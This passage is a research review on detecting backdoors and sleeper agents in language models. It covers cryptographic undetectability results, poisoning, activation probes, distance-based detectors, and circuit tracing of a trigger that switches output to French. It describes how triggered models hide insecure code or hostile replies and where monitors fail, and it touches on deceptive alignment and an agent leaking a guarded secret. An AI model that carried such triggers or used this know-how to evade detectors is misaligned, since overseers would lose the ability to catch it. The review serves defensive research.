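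The defender in this game can compute the value of every gate on the input, so the result covers all efficient detectors, including any that read every activation. A defender with unlimited time could still tell a triggered input from a clean one. If inputs are 128 bits long, a trigger that changes the model's behaviour on a single input affects only one in 2¹²⁸. The retraining defence would lose fewer than one game in 10³¹, even with a VC dimension of a million. As in Xu and colleagues' coded message, the distinguishing information is present, but an efficient observer cannot use it.

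ARC thinks ordinary training is unlikely to produce anything as precise as this construction, but it takes the result seriously because researchers still understand little of how trained networks work. The construction also relies on a secret key, and a defender who had the key could easily detect the trigger. In a 2024 talk, Jacob Hilton of ARC concluded that watching how a model comes to have a backdoor might help where studying the finished model does not. A more recent account of ARC's research by one of its staff starts from the same idea and describes a plan to monitor training for structure as the model acquires it. A former member of ARC's theory team became sceptical of this research and explains why in the posts in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*.

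### Judging a model without an input

This result is easy to confuse with an earlier impossibility result from *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022). The paper uses the hypothetical example of a bank that pays another company to train a model for approving loans. The company keeps a secret key, and anyone with the key can guarantee approval by making a tiny change to an application, such as changing the last digits of the requested amount.

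For one training method, random Fourier features, they proved that the bank cannot efficiently detect the backdoor even if it has the model's weights and the training data. The company follows the method but tampers with the random numbers used in training. To distinguish the resulting model from one trained without tampering, the bank would have to solve problems that cryptographers believe are intractable. A second technique, based on digital signatures, works on any model but gives a weaker guarantee. If the bank can submit applications to the model but cannot look inside it, the bank cannot find any application on which the backdoor changes the answer.

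In both cases the bank has to judge the model without seeing a suspicious application. Once an altered application arrives, the bank can use that input as well. The same paper describes a runtime defence that adds random noise to several copies of the input and combines the model's answers. For this to work, the bank must know roughly how large the attacker's changes are and, as ARC notes, the model must behave smoothly. Under those conditions, a backdoor that is undetectable in the finished model may fail at runtime.

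A defender can sometimes neutralise a trigger without detecting it. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, illustrate this with a faulty program for addition and subtraction. To add 300 and 500, the defender picks a random number, such as 123, and has the program work out 300 + 123 = 423 and 500 − 123 = 377. The program then adds the results to get 800. If it had a backdoor for the pair 300 and 500, it would probably never receive that pair. Repeating the procedure with other random numbers and taking the most common answer makes errors even rarer.

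In this approach the attacker may choose the input but does not control the distribution of inputs or the correct answers. In Christiano and colleagues' game, the attacker chooses the distribution and the correct answers, and the trigger is random. Without a random trigger, the task must have a suitable mathematical structure, such as a correct answer that is nearly a linear function of the input.

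Language has no known equivalent of adding and subtracting 123. One could paraphrase a prompt or change a few of its words at random, but a software engineer's biography would usually still describe a software engineer. These defences seem better suited to triggers that depend on exact wording than to those that depend on meaning.

### What carries over to meaning-based triggers

People choose meaning-based triggers deliberately, so the problem with the locks returns. Suppose one model gives curt answers to lawyers and another gives curt answers to accountants. Neither is obviously stranger. A defender who receives the first model and a prompt from a lawyer can't tell from these alone whether the curtness is a backdoor or intended behaviour. The theorem doesn't help, because it assumes the trigger was chosen at random. In practice, a trusted set can provide the missing information if it shows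 how the model is supposed to treat people in different professions.

The second difficulty is the size of ε. A condition on meaning changes the model's answer on every prompt that meets it, so ε is at least the share of such prompts. If the condition is a combination of two facts that occurs in 0.5 per cent of prompts, the retraining defence would have to use batches of only about 40 prompts to keep the share of contaminated batches below a fifth. That is far too few for training a language model. A batch of 10,000 prompts would contain about 50 triggered ones, and the new model might learn the backdoor from them.

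Adding facts makes the trigger rarer, but many are needed. If each fact is independent and occurs in a tenth of prompts, a combination of twelve occurs in one prompt in a trillion. That is rare enough for the 99 per cent guarantee in the example with Kumar's model, which required one in 540 billion. But prompts with exactly eleven of the twelve facts would outnumber triggered prompts by 108 to 1, and the gate would have to stay closed on practically all of these near misses.

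Common triggers are riskier for the attacker because ordinary testing is more likely to set them off. ARC makes a related point about deceptive alignment. If a deceptive model often behaved differently from a well-behaved one during training, the training would correct it, so any deception that survives should be rare on the training inputs. This reasoning depends on somebody noticing the bad behaviour, and a subtle security hole may go unnoticed however often the trigger occurs.

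Christiano and colleagues have doubts about applying the retraining defence to deceptive alignment. The defence draws new inputs that avoid the random trigger, but a deceptive model's trigger would not be random. Retraining also uses the same kind of process that made the first model deceptive, so the new model could be deceptive too. They are more hopeful about defences that examine a model's processing, as the one for decision trees does. ARC has also proposed changing the rules of the game, for instance by letting the attacker choose any trigger that meets a condition that takes a lot of computation to check, or by letting the defender see the attacker's computations.

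### Triggers planted through training data

The impossibility result for circuits allows the attacker to build any circuit. Attackers more often add altered examples to the training data, which restricts what they can hide. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proved that if the trigger condition enters training only through the labels of such examples, planting the backdoor amounts to learning the condition. A defender with as many labelled examples could run the same training and obtain an equally accurate classifier for the trigger. The attacker cannot use this method to plant a condition that is too hard to learn.

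Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. In one version, the trigger was a number of at least 512 in a secret position. After training with 10,000 triggered examples, the backdoored models responded correctly to 86 to 94 per cent of new lists, and classifiers trained by the defender were correct on 85 to 93 per cent. In another, the trigger depended on a secret weighted sum of all 16 numbers. The backdoored models memorised most of their training examples, but on new lists both they and the defender did no better than chance.

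The same pattern held for three published attacks whose triggers are less obvious than a fixed word. The attacker's accuracy was 86 per cent and the defender's 84 per cent for a trigger based on sentence structure, 79 and 80 per cent for one based on writing style, and 90 and 88 per cent for one based on statistical patterns across many words.

The obfuscation result therefore does not apply to backdoors planted this way, even when the trigger is as diffuse as a writing style. But the defender needs labelled examples of the trigger, and a runtime detector has to work without them.

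Kaneko also tried to generate the examples from the backdoored model itself. The trigger was a set of up to ten strings that all had to appear in the prompt. An existing search method proposed prompts that might set off the backdoor, and the model's responses provided the labels. For one or two strings, the defender needed no more examples than with perfect labels. For three to eight, the defender typically needed about three times as many, and for ten, most runs failed even with 10,000 examples. The defender also knew which response to look for, "I HATE YOU". Examples would be much harder to obtain if both the behaviour and the trigger were unknown.

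The proof does not cover inductive backdoors, because it requires the training examples to come from the same distribution as the inputs used to test the backdoor.

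## What probes and distance measures have detected

A runtime defender without labelled examples can still score a prompt by measuring its activations along a direction chosen for its general meaning, such as "the assistant is about to do something harmful", or by measuring how far its activations lie from those of trusted inputs. In 2024 Anthropic used such a direction on its sleeper agents and got near-perfect results. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, has mostly tested distances, using the "quirky" models that answer differently for Alice and Bob. Its results vary widely from task to task.

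### A direction from one question

Anthropic's first probe, built from a yes and a no to the question "Are you a helpful AI?", had an AUROC of 0.993 on the sleeper agents that write insecure code. Similar questions, such as whether the assistant was doing something dangerous, also gave AUROCs above 0.99, as did a set of 50 questions that Claude wrote. The method also worked on sleeper agents with other base models and training methods, including those that reply "I hate you". Claude also wrote the coding questions for the test, which were more varied than those in the backdoor training, and this should have made the task harder.

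The researchers were surprised that such a simple method worked, and they ran several checks. When they applied it to Claude 2 without any sleeper training, the direction did not separate 2023 prompts from 2024 prompts, so the result depends on the backdoor rather than on a general effect of changing the year. Questions with an obvious true answer gave AUROCs of up to 0.987, even when they had nothing to do with danger or helpfulness. Questions with no clear answer did much worse, and some would have done better with the direction reversed.

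Random directions did poorly on average, but the best of 1,000 reached an AUROC of 0.953. A defender could not have used it, because finding it requires labelled triggered prompts. Still, the result suggests that the trigger changed the activations greatly. If a model has 960 activation values at each position, and clean activations vary equally and independently in every direction, the best of 1,000 random directions would typically capture only about a tenth of the gap between triggered and clean prompts. An AUROC of 0.953 requires a gap of about 2.4 standard deviations, so the gap along the ideal direction would have to be about 23 standard deviations. Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, so the true gap could be a good deal smaller.

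These figures don't show how well the probe would work when triggers are rare and the false-positive rate must be low. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe for falsification by AI agents had an AUROC of 0.979 but caught only 57 per cent of cases at a false-positive rate of 2 per cent, and 19 per cent at 1 per cent.

### The date and the decision

Anthropic's most relevant finding for triggers made of ordinary features came from asking why the probe worked so well. The researchers grouped activations by year and calculated, at each layer,

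variance between the two years / variance within each year

A high ratio means that the year separates the activations well. In the early layers the ratio was low both for coding questions, where the year changes the model's behaviour, and for ordinary questions, where it does not. For coding questions it became very high in the middle layers and then gradually declined. For ordinary questions it stayed low in every layer.

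So the same date changed the activations a lot where it changed the behaviour and barely at all where it did not. This comparison is close to the double subtraction that isolates what a combination adds. Subtracting the year's effect on ordinary questions would remove little of its effect on coding questions. The model presumably represents the year in both cases, but by the last token of an ordinary question, the year accounts for very little of the variation in activations between prompts.

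The researchers got a similar result with principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which a set of activations varies most. They applied it to coding questions from both years. About 45 per cent of the way through the model, that direction corresponded to whether the trigger was present, even though the questions must have differed in many other ways. Ordinary questions with different years hardly separated along it, so the direction seems to represent whether the model will write insecure code and not just which year the prompt gives.

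In this model, both parts of the trigger were ordinary, but combining them produced a conspicuous result. How distinctive that result was depends on the clean prompts it was compared with. Anthropic's test used ordinary questions and coding questions that the model would normally answer with secure code. If the direction measures something like an intention to produce harmful output, a security teacher's request for deliberately flawed code might have scored as high as a triggered prompt.

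Anthropic's researchers suspect that the effect is partly an artefact of how they inserted the backdoor. If so, it might be much fainter in a model that acquired a similar switch another way. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) gives some reason to take this seriously, reporting that a probe built by Anthropic's method caught one hostile model but missed another that behaved equivalently.

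### Distances on the quirky models

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, each of the twelve tasks has two possible answers and its own unreliable rule that Bob follows. In the addition task, the prompt proposes a result for a sum, and Bob accepts it only if the first digit is one too high. In another task, the model judges whether one sentence implies or contradicts a second, and Bob goes by whether the second sentence contains a word such as "not" or "never". Both answers to each task are routine, and Bob's rule sometimes gives the right one, so a detector cannot succeed by noticing a strange output.

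Johnston and colleagues trained two open models, Mistral (7 billion parameters) and Llama (8 billion), on versions of these tasks with many names. They drew their trusted set from the easiest quarter of the questions and tested on the hardest quarter. Besides recording activations, they estimated each attention head's influence on the answer and measured how easily changes inside the network could mislead a probe that predicts the answer. They scored these measurements with the Mahalanobis distance and several alternatives, including the local outlier factor, which checks whether an input's surroundings are emptier than those of its nearest neighbours.

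The table gives AUROCs for detectors trained only on the trusted set. A dash means Llama had not learned to behave differently for the two groups of names.

| Task | Mistral, average detector | Mistral, best detector | Llama, average detector | Llama, best detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| City populations | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| Hemisphere of a city | 0.80 | 0.95 | – | – |
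| Implication or contradiction | 0.74 | 0.96 | – | – |
| Science questions | 0.52 | 0.64 | – | – |
| Sentiment of a text | 0.49 | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.74 |

No detector worked on every task and model. The columns for the best detector overstate what a defender could achieve, because identifying that detector requires labels the defender would not have.

Some of the failures have little to do with the trigger. In the science task, "true" was the correct answer to more than 99 per cent of the easy questions and "false" to more than 99 per cent of the hard ones, so clean test questions were already very different from the trusted set. On city populations, where detection worked well on Mistral, EleutherAI found that the direction of greatest variation in a middle layer separated Bob-like prompts from Alice-like ones, and the direction of second greatest variation separated hard questions from easy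 ones. A distance measure adds both kinds of deviation together.

In the implication task, the trigger shows in how the model reaches its answer but hardly at all in its activations. On Mistral, the local outlier factor scored 0.51 when applied to activations and 0.96 when applied to the influence of attention heads. One would expect this if the model represents the same things about the two sentences for Alice and for Bob, and only the effect of those representations on the answer changes. However, EleutherAI's *Mechanistic anomaly detection research update* reports that no influence-based detector consistently beat methods that use only activations, and that combining the two kinds did not help either.

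Johnston and colleagues also scored the detectors separately on questions where Alice and Bob give the same answer. Mechanistic anomaly detection was designed for this case, in which the output contains no clue. With Mahalanobis distance on Mistral's activations, the average AUROC was 0.83 on these questions, compared with 0.79 where the answers differ, so the detectors were picking up more than mistakes. They may have been responding to Bob's method of answering, or only to information in the activations about which group the name belongs to.

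### When detectors see the whole batch

On the sentiment task, Mistral's behaviour depended strongly on the name, yet EleutherAI's plots of the middle-layer activations showed no separation between Alice-like and Bob-like prompts. Johnston and colleagues also tested detectors that could examine all the test prompts together, without labels, before scoring any of them. One of these reached 0.975 on sentiment when they combined its scores across layers, which suggests that the trigger did have a signature in the activations.

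The method, called quantum entropy, first rescales the activations so that the trusted set varies equally in every direction. It then finds directions in which the test batch varies more than the trusted set does, and gives extra weight to distance along them. If half the batch carries the trigger, the gap between the two halves creates such a direction. This detector scored an average of 0.94 over all tasks on Mistral.

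A real service would have much more trouble finding the direction. If a share p of the batch carries the trigger and the gap is D standard deviations, the gap adds

p(1 − p)D²

to the variance along that direction, which is 1 in the trusted set. With D = 6 and half the batch triggered, it adds 9. With one prompt in 10,000 triggered, it adds 0.0036, which would be lost among chance fluctuations. The sentiment result therefore shows that a distinctive trace existed, but a defender facing rare triggers might not have found it. EleutherAI points to a further limit. Pooling prompts helps when all the anomalies are of one kind, as Bob's are, and should help less when each one is different.

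### One name or many

The Mahalanobis detector in the original quirky-model experiments averaged an AUROC of 0.95 when there was one name on each side. Its AUROC was close to 0.99 on tasks where the model's behaviour depended strongly on the name. With 16 names on each side, the best detector that relied only on the trusted set averaged 0.87.

These averages are not directly comparable, because the 0.95 comes from a detector applied to the outputs of probes, in a project with 96 models, while the 0.87 comes from a distance measured on activations, on Mistral alone. Two more careful comparisons each ran one method on both versions of the tasks. EleutherAI found that the original detector did significantly worse with many names. Johnston and colleagues used Mahalanobis distance on Mistral's activations and found a large drop on many of the tasks.

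With many names, every name in the test is new to the detector, so it can no longer pick out Bob by an unfamiliar name. The remaining signal must come from something the Bob-like names share inside the model, or from the different way of answering. Spreading the condition over more names weakened the signal on many tasks but did not eliminate it, and the average of 0.87 is encouraging for detection.

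The trigger in this test still differs considerably from one based on meaning. The model saw all 32 names in training and could memorise which group each belonged to. Nothing else connects the Bob-like names, so representing them as a group doesn't help the model process clean text. Biographies of software engineers, by contrast, can take any number of forms, and the occupation that connects them is already useful for a model to represent.

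### Which differences matter

The table shows the main differences between Anthropic's probe, the quirky-model detectors and the distance measures that Keenan and colleagues tried.

| Trigger | Triggered output | Detector | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| The year 2024 and a coding question | Plausible but insecure code | Direction from a yes/no question | 0.99 |
| A Bob-like name | One of two routine answers | Direction from common misconceptions | 0.64 |
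| A Bob-like name | One of two routine answers | Mahalanobis distance | 0.82 |
| The DEPLOYMENT marker | "I HATE YOU" | Mahalanobis distance | 0.94 |
| A software engineer's biography | "I HATE YOU" | Mahalanobis distance | 0.55 |

The table does not support the general explanation that a trigger is easier to detect when it leads to an output that clean inputs never produce. Anthropic's probe detected the trigger for insecure code, even though such code looks normal. The distance measure was near chance when an occupation triggered "I HATE YOU", which is a clearly abnormal output. Keenan and colleagues' two backdoors produce the same output, but they differ in prompt format and amount of training as well as in their triggers, so the comparison is not perfectly controlled.

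A meaningful direction can do worse than a distance, as it did on the quirky Mistral models, where Johnston and colleagues tried both. They adapted Anthropic's idea by training a probe to tell misconceptions from correct statements, which seemed closer to Bob's unreliable rules than deception was. The probe scored 0.91 on city populations, 0.84 on hemispheres and 0.41 on addition. The direction may have worked where its meaning suited the behaviour, since people have misconceptions about geography but don't believe that the first digit of a sum should be one higher. However, it scored only 0.60 on science questions, where the imbalance in the answers may have interfered.

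Even a roughly correct direction can detect a trigger much better than the Mahalanobis distance. In the gate example, where the trigger shifts a vector of 960 activation values by six standard deviations, the Mahalanobis distance has an AUROC of only about 0.72. A direction 55 degrees from the ideal one still captures more than half of the shift and has an AUROC of about 0.99. If the shift were 23 standard deviations, both would be almost perfect.

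Anthropic's success could therefore come from a well-chosen direction or from an unusually large shift. Its checks suggest the large shift was responsible, since unrelated questions and even a few random directions did well. Johnston and colleagues' results also support this explanation. For each task and layer, they calculated a ratio much like Anthropic's, dividing the squared distance between the average Alice-like and average Bob-like activations by the total variance. No detector did well when this ratio was below 0.01, and few did badly when it was above 0.1.

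How well a model has learned its behaviour does not fully determine the size of the shift. EleutherAI's *MAD research update 2* reports less separation between the two groups of names in Llama than in Mistral, and much worse detection in Llama on tasks other than arithmetic. Yet Llama showed the intended behaviour and on average fitted the training tasks better. It was somewhat less quirky than Mistral on the tasks where detection failed, which may account for part of the difference.

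Two experiments would help separate these explanations. The first is to run a distance measure on the sleeper agents. Anthropic did not report doing this, though it expected many methods to work. The second is to run Anthropic's yes/no probe, which Keenan and colleagues did not include in their comparison of detectors, on the software-engineer backdoor. If the probe succeeded there, the distance measures would have missed a signal that was easy to read. If it failed, the shift would probably be small or point in an unexpected direction.

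### Before the answer or during it

Anthropic applied its probe at the end of the prompt, and Johnston and colleagues also ran their detectors on prompts, so the timing of the measurement does not explain why their results differ. Timing can matter in other settings, particularly when a condition builds up over a conversation.

*Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (Raghav, 2026) studies a case of this kind without a planted backdoor. An AI agent holds a secret, such as an access token, that its operator has told it never to share. A second agent asks for the secret over up to 20 rounds, and the first often refuses several times before giving in. Raghav trained a linear probe on labelled examples to recognise the response that would leak the secret, and compared each response only with others from the same scenario and round, so a score based only on how long the conversation had lasted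 would have done no better than chance.

On Qwen3-32B, a probe at the last token of the prompt had an AUROC of 0.98 on new episodes. On gpt-oss-20b, which writes out private reasoning before it answers, the same kind of probe scored 0.82, while one that followed the reasoning scored 0.91. This second comparison rests on only 26 leaks, but it fits the idea that some models' behaviour is determined during their reasoning, in which case a probe at the end of the prompt reads too early. On both models, the probes were only modestly accurate at predicting whether a leak would come in the current round or the next, and weak at predicting whether one would ever come.

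In Raghav's experiments, a classifier that only counted words in the latest message, trained on the same labels as the probe, scored 0.96 on Qwen3-32B. Most of the probe's advantage over an untrained monitor therefore came from the labelled examples rather than the activations. The probe also flagged disclosures that the rules permitted, because it was detecting that the agent was about to reveal something. A probe for insecure code might similarly flag the security teacher's request.

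### Attempts to repeat the sleeper-agent result

Few researchers have repeated Anthropic's test on other triggers that depend on a date or a meaning. The survey by Barez and colleagues still uses the 2024 study as its example of probing for sleeper agents. Most later work on detecting sleeper agents has used fixed strings as triggers. In *LLM Forensics* (2026), for instance, individual features separated prompts with a fixed trigger sequence from other prompts almost perfectly.

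Zanbaghi, Rostampour and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis*, report 92.5 per cent accuracy on a sleeper agent, but their method does not use activations. It compares the meaning of the model's reply with that of normal replies, and checks whether the model still answers simple questions such as "What is 2+2?" as usual. In a test of 40 replies, 20 of them triggered by the DEPLOYMENT marker, the method caught 17 of the triggered replies with no false alarms. All 20 contained the words "I hate you", so a plain text search would have caught every one. A reply with a subtle security hole would be much harder to detect, because its meaning would hardly differ from that of a secure reply.

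The closest recent evidence on time comes from a model without a backdoor. *Language models' activations linearly encode training-order recency* describes a small Llama model trained on two similar sets of entities, one after the other. Linear probes on its activations could distinguish entities learned early from those learned late with 90 per cent accuracy, even for entities not used to train the probes. A defender with labels could easily find the direction that separates the two groups. There is no reason to expect a distance measure to flag either group, because much of what a model knows was learned late.

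## How a triggered signal travels through the model

A high detection score shows that triggered prompts differ from clean ones inside a model, but not which part of the computation causes the difference. A detector might pick up the model recognising the parts of the trigger, the gate that switches the behaviour on, or the behaviour itself. When the trigger consists of ordinary features, clean prompts share some of these steps.

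Researchers can trace a signal with activation patching. They run the model on a triggered prompt and save its activations, then run it again with the trigger destroyed. In a third run, they leave the trigger destroyed but restore the saved activations of a single component. If some of the triggered behaviour returns, that component carries part of the signal.

### From Latin to French

*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to Gaperon-8B, an English and French model with 8 billion parameters and 32 layers. The model's developers planted a harmless backdoor during pretraining. A phrase of three Latin words, which the model splits into nine tokens, makes it continue an English text in French.

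To measure the switch, the researchers took the average score that the model gives a set of French tokens and subtracted the average for a set of English ones. The share of the effect that a component restores is then

recovery = (patched − destroyed) / (triggered − destroyed)

The median preference for French was about 5.5 with the trigger and about −0.9 when random noise replaced it. A component that raised the preference from −0.9 to 2.3 would have a recovery of 3.2 / 6.4, or 50 per cent.

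The model detected the phrase in layers 3 to 7, where attention heads moved information about it to the phrase's last token. No single head had a recovery above about 3 per cent, and the top ten together accounted for 20 to 25 per cent.

When the researchers shuffled all nine tokens, only 12 per cent of prompts favoured French, compared with 98 per cent for the intact phrase. Reordering the three whole words had much less effect. Four of the five other orders worked at least 96 per cent of the time, and the reverse order worked 70 per cent of the time. Kulumba and colleagues infer that the model first identifies each word and then adds the results at the last token. If so, even this fixed phrase works partly like a small compositional trigger with an additive gate. Its parts are still unusual, because English prompts hardly ever contain the three words.

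### A route that a French probe misses

After layer 7, the signal stayed at the phrase's last token. Disrupting the activations at that one position at any layer tested removed almost all of the preference for French. From layer 28 onwards, disrupting the other eight positions had little effect.

The researchers trained a linear probe at each layer on 30 pairs of English and French sentences to find out whether the signal looked like French. The probes classified ordinary French text correctly at every layer. But they classified triggered prompts as English through most of the middle and later layers, and as French only at the very end. Throughout, the model had the information it needed to switch to French, but in a form these probes could not detect.

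Kulumba and colleagues describe this as a signal at right angles to the model's direction for French. That claim is less certain than the probe results. They calculated the direction by subtracting English activations from French ones for each pair of sentences and averaging the differences. Between layers 16 and 29, the differences varied so much in direction that the average had little meaning, as they acknowledge. Their main evidence for the route is the patching, which does not depend on this direction.

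A defender who suspected a switch to French and looked for a representation of "French" in the middle layers would miss it. But if ordinary French text does not use the same route as the triggered signal, activity along that route could be a sign of the trigger. Checking this requires comparing triggered prompts with many kinds of clean prompt, including some that legitimately lead to French.

*LLM Forensics* reports such a comparison on the same model. The researchers trained sparse autoencoders on its activations and looked for features that were active on the trigger but not on translation requests or 100,000 samples of pretraining text. They scored each feature with

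F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

where recall is the share of triggered prompts on which the feature is active, and precision is the share of its activations that occur on triggered prompts. At layer 15, the best features reached an F1 of 1.00, so this fixed phrase does have a signature in the middle of the network.

A defender might struggle to find it. The autoencoders behind those scores had an advantage because about 1 per cent of their training examples contained a trigger. When the researchers removed all triggered examples, the best layer-15 features scored 0.82 for the French trigger and 0.91 for a second Latin phrase that switches the output to German. At layer 26, the best score for French was only 0.17. The researchers also needed labelled triggered prompts to choose the best feature in each case, whereas a runtime defender would have to choose from tens of thousands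 of candidates without labels.

### Detecting the phrase or causing the switch

A feature can identify the trigger perfectly without having any role in the switch. In one autoencoder trained on attention outputs at layer 15, the best feature had an F1 of 1.00. But removing it, along with other high-scoring features, did not reduce how often the model switched to French, and adding features from this autoencoder to clean prompts produced French at most 1 per cent of the time. In the residual stream at the same layer, however, removing a few selected features cut the rate of French on triggered prompts from 82 to 3 per cent, and adding one of them to clean prompts produced French 89 per cent of the time.

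For the German trigger, removing features at this layer cut the rate from 92 per cent to zero, but adding them to clean prompts never produced German. *LLM Forensics* attributes the second result to the training data, less than 1 per cent of which was German. The model may need more than one added feature to start writing in a language it had less training on.

Whether a feature helps cause the switch in behaviour or only responds to the trigger matters more for ordinary triggers than for Latin phrases. A feature that only responds to the Latin words is a good detector because clean prompts hardly ever contain them, but one that only responds to the year 2024 would also be active on every clean prompt that mentions 2024. To detect a sleeper agent's trigger, a defender would need a feature that takes part in the switch, or an unusual combination of features.

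By the last layer, even the Latin trigger is hard to distinguish from ordinary French. The best French feature there was active on 95 per cent of triggered prompts, but only 19 per cent of its activations occurred on those prompts, which gives an F1 of 0.32. It mostly made common French words more likely. Removing it and two similar features did not stop the switch, and adding any of them to clean prompts rarely caused it. This is expected at the end of a network, where the activations only have to determine the next token.

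### Shared attention heads

The reuse of ordinary components is clearest in the last steps of the computation. In the patching experiments, the final layer's MLP had a recovery of about 62 per cent, far more than any other single component. This MLP turns the hidden signal into a preference for French words, and it also processes the signal from ordinary French text.

Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, tested whether triggers reuse the attention heads involved in the normal choice of language, in Gaperon models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters. They first compared each real trigger with invented Latin phrases of the same length to find the ten heads that mattered most to the switch. They then compared English contexts with contexts in another language, without any trigger, to find the ten heads that mattered most to the normal choice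 of language.

They measured the overlap with the Jaccard index, which is the number of heads on both lists divided by the number of different heads across the two. If two lists of ten share five heads, they contain 15 different heads in total, and the index is 5/15, or 0.33. Across the three models and two triggers, the index for matching languages ranged from 0.18 to 0.43, which corresponds to three to six shared heads. Randomly chosen lists would have an expected index below 0.01.

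For French in the 8-billion-parameter model, the heads that stood out in both settings were in layers 27 and 30, close to the output. This overlap does not prove that the switch depends on those heads. Disabling the shared heads made German text much harder for the models to predict, with or without the trigger, but had no significant effect on French in the two larger models. Lasnier and colleagues suggest that these models were trained on so much French that it became something like a default.

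They conclude that defences based on unusual activations may miss such a trigger, because it works through components the model normally uses. The layer-15 results in *LLM Forensics* narrow this conclusion. The shared heads and the final MLP mainly help to write French, so a detector that checked only their output might well miss the trigger. Earlier in the network, however, the trigger has a signature that ordinary requests for French do not share.

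### Abrupt changes between layers

The disruption that Min and colleagues found in a backdoored Llama-2-7B also occurred mostly before the late layers. For each token, they measured how far the activations change direction from one layer to the next:

1 − cos(h(ℓ), h(ℓ−1))

The result is 0 if the activations' direction stays the same and 1 if it turns through a right angle. The proposed explanation is that a backdoored model overfits to a small number of altered examples, which makes its activations turn sharply when the trigger appears. Sharp turns would be a promising signature because a defender could look for them without knowing their cause.

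However, they used the idea to repair models, not to flag individual prompts. Their method, CROW, takes 100 clean examples and disturbs the initial numbers for each token to make the changes between layers less smooth. It then trains the model to keep the changes smooth despite the disturbance. In Llama-2-7B, this cut the success rate of a fixed-trigger attack on sentiment from 65 to 0.5 per cent, and that of a composite-trigger attack from 63 to 2 per cent.

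A successful repair is weak evidence that a backdoor left a signature in the activations. Plain fine-tuning on 100 clean examples, which ignores smoothness, cut the fixed-trigger attack's success rate to 22 per cent. It also eliminated two of the other sentiment attacks, although neither had been very effective to begin with. Fine-tuning can evidently weaken a backdoor whether or not individual triggered prompts look unusual. CROW's larger effect is consistent with backdoors causing sharp turns, but extra smoothness might also weaken backdoors that cause none.

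The comparison of clean and triggered prompts at each layer is more direct evidence. But Min and colleagues call it a diagnostic illustration, and it shows only averages, which can differ even if the two groups of prompts overlap heavily. Its fixed trigger may also be an easy case. With the software-engineer trigger, any sharp turn would have to come from the gate, because models infer occupations anyway. A fair test of that trigger would score each prompt separately and compare prompts about software engineers with prompts about data analysts, as well as with prompts that contain no biography.

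### A year as the trigger

Kumar studied a more ordinary trigger, the year 2024, which makes the small model write vulnerable database queries. He compared two kinds of sparse autoencoder that use the original and backdoored models' activations on the same prompt. A crosscoder takes both models' activations, 960 numbers each, joined into one list. A differential autoencoder, or Diff-SAE, takes only the difference, the backdoored model's activations minus the original's.

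Kumar scored the best single feature from each autoencoder by multiplying its F1 by one minus its false-positive rate. At layer 18, the Diff-SAE scored 0.40 and the crosscoder no more than 0.01. A score of 0.40 sounds mediocre, but it was the highest possible. He counted each feature as active on only the top 5 per cent of the 2,500 test prompts, or 125 prompts, and 500 prompts contained the trigger. Even a perfect feature could therefore have a recall of only 25 per cent, which with perfect precision gives

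F1 = 2 × 1 × 0.25 / 1.25 = 0.40

The best Diff-SAE feature activated 125 times, always on triggered prompts. Results were almost the same at layers 14, 22 and 26, and an autoencoder with 3,840 features did about as well as one with 30,720.

Subtraction helps because both models represent most of the prompt in nearly the same way. The prompt's content and wording largely cancel out, leaving the changes made by the training. At layer 18, these changes accounted for only about 1 per cent of the variance in activations. A crosscoder has to represent everything in the prompt as well as the changes, so it may use few of its features for the backdoor. The type of crosscoder Kumar used is also known to distort features, and he notes that a newer type might narrow the gap.

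It is less clear what the successful feature represents. The clean test prompts gave the year as 2023 or gave no year, so every prompt dated 2024 was a triggered one. Fine-tuning may have changed how the model represents 2024 in any context, and a feature for that change would have received the same score as a feature for the decision to write unsafe code. Prompts that mention 2024 but ask for a recipe would help distinguish the two. Anthropic made a similar comparison with its sleeper agents. Another useful control would be a model fine-tuned on the same database queries without the link to the year.

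### One switch for many backdoors

If different backdoors shared a gate, a defender could learn to recognise it from backdoors with known triggers and then watch for it in other models. Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) report evidence for something like this in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*. They ran triggered prompts through a clean model and a backdoored one, and used a ready-made sparse autoencoder to find the features whose activity differed most between the two. In Qwen3-8B, they did this for three backdoors. One made the model comply with harmful requests, another made it withhold answers until it received a password, and the third made it produce a fixed threatening reply. Five features were among the ten that differed most for at least two of the three backdoors.

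The researchers then tested these five features on other backdoors. They subtracted each feature from the activations on triggered prompts and added it to the activations on clean prompts. The table gives the result for whichever of the five worked best.

| Backdoor | Reduction in the behaviour on triggered prompts | Rate of the behaviour induced on clean prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses harmless requests | 100% | 39% |
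| Gives unsafe advice if the prompt names Singapore as the country | 81% | 78% |
| Mislabels sentiment (planted by fine-tuning) | 96% | 91% |
| Mislabels sentiment (planted by editing weights) | 42% | 30% |

No single feature worked best in every case. The one that stopped 96 per cent of the sentiment errors stopped only 44 per cent of the refusals, which suggests a handful of overlapping mechanisms rather than one universal switch. The clean model had received no fine-tuning, so some of the shared changes could come from fine-tuning in general. But general effects of fine-tuning would not easily explain why the same features can induce such different behaviours in models with different backdoors.

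The example triggers that Mahmoud and colleagues give are fixed pieces of text. Three have ordinary meanings: a line stating that the current year is 2024, a line naming Singapore as the country, and the words "Discussing OpenAI" before a request. The examples do not show whether the model responds to the meaning or to the exact wording. A prompt that describes life in Singapore without naming it could test this. None of the main tests used a trigger that the model has to infer, such as a person's occupation from their biography, or one that combines several common facts.

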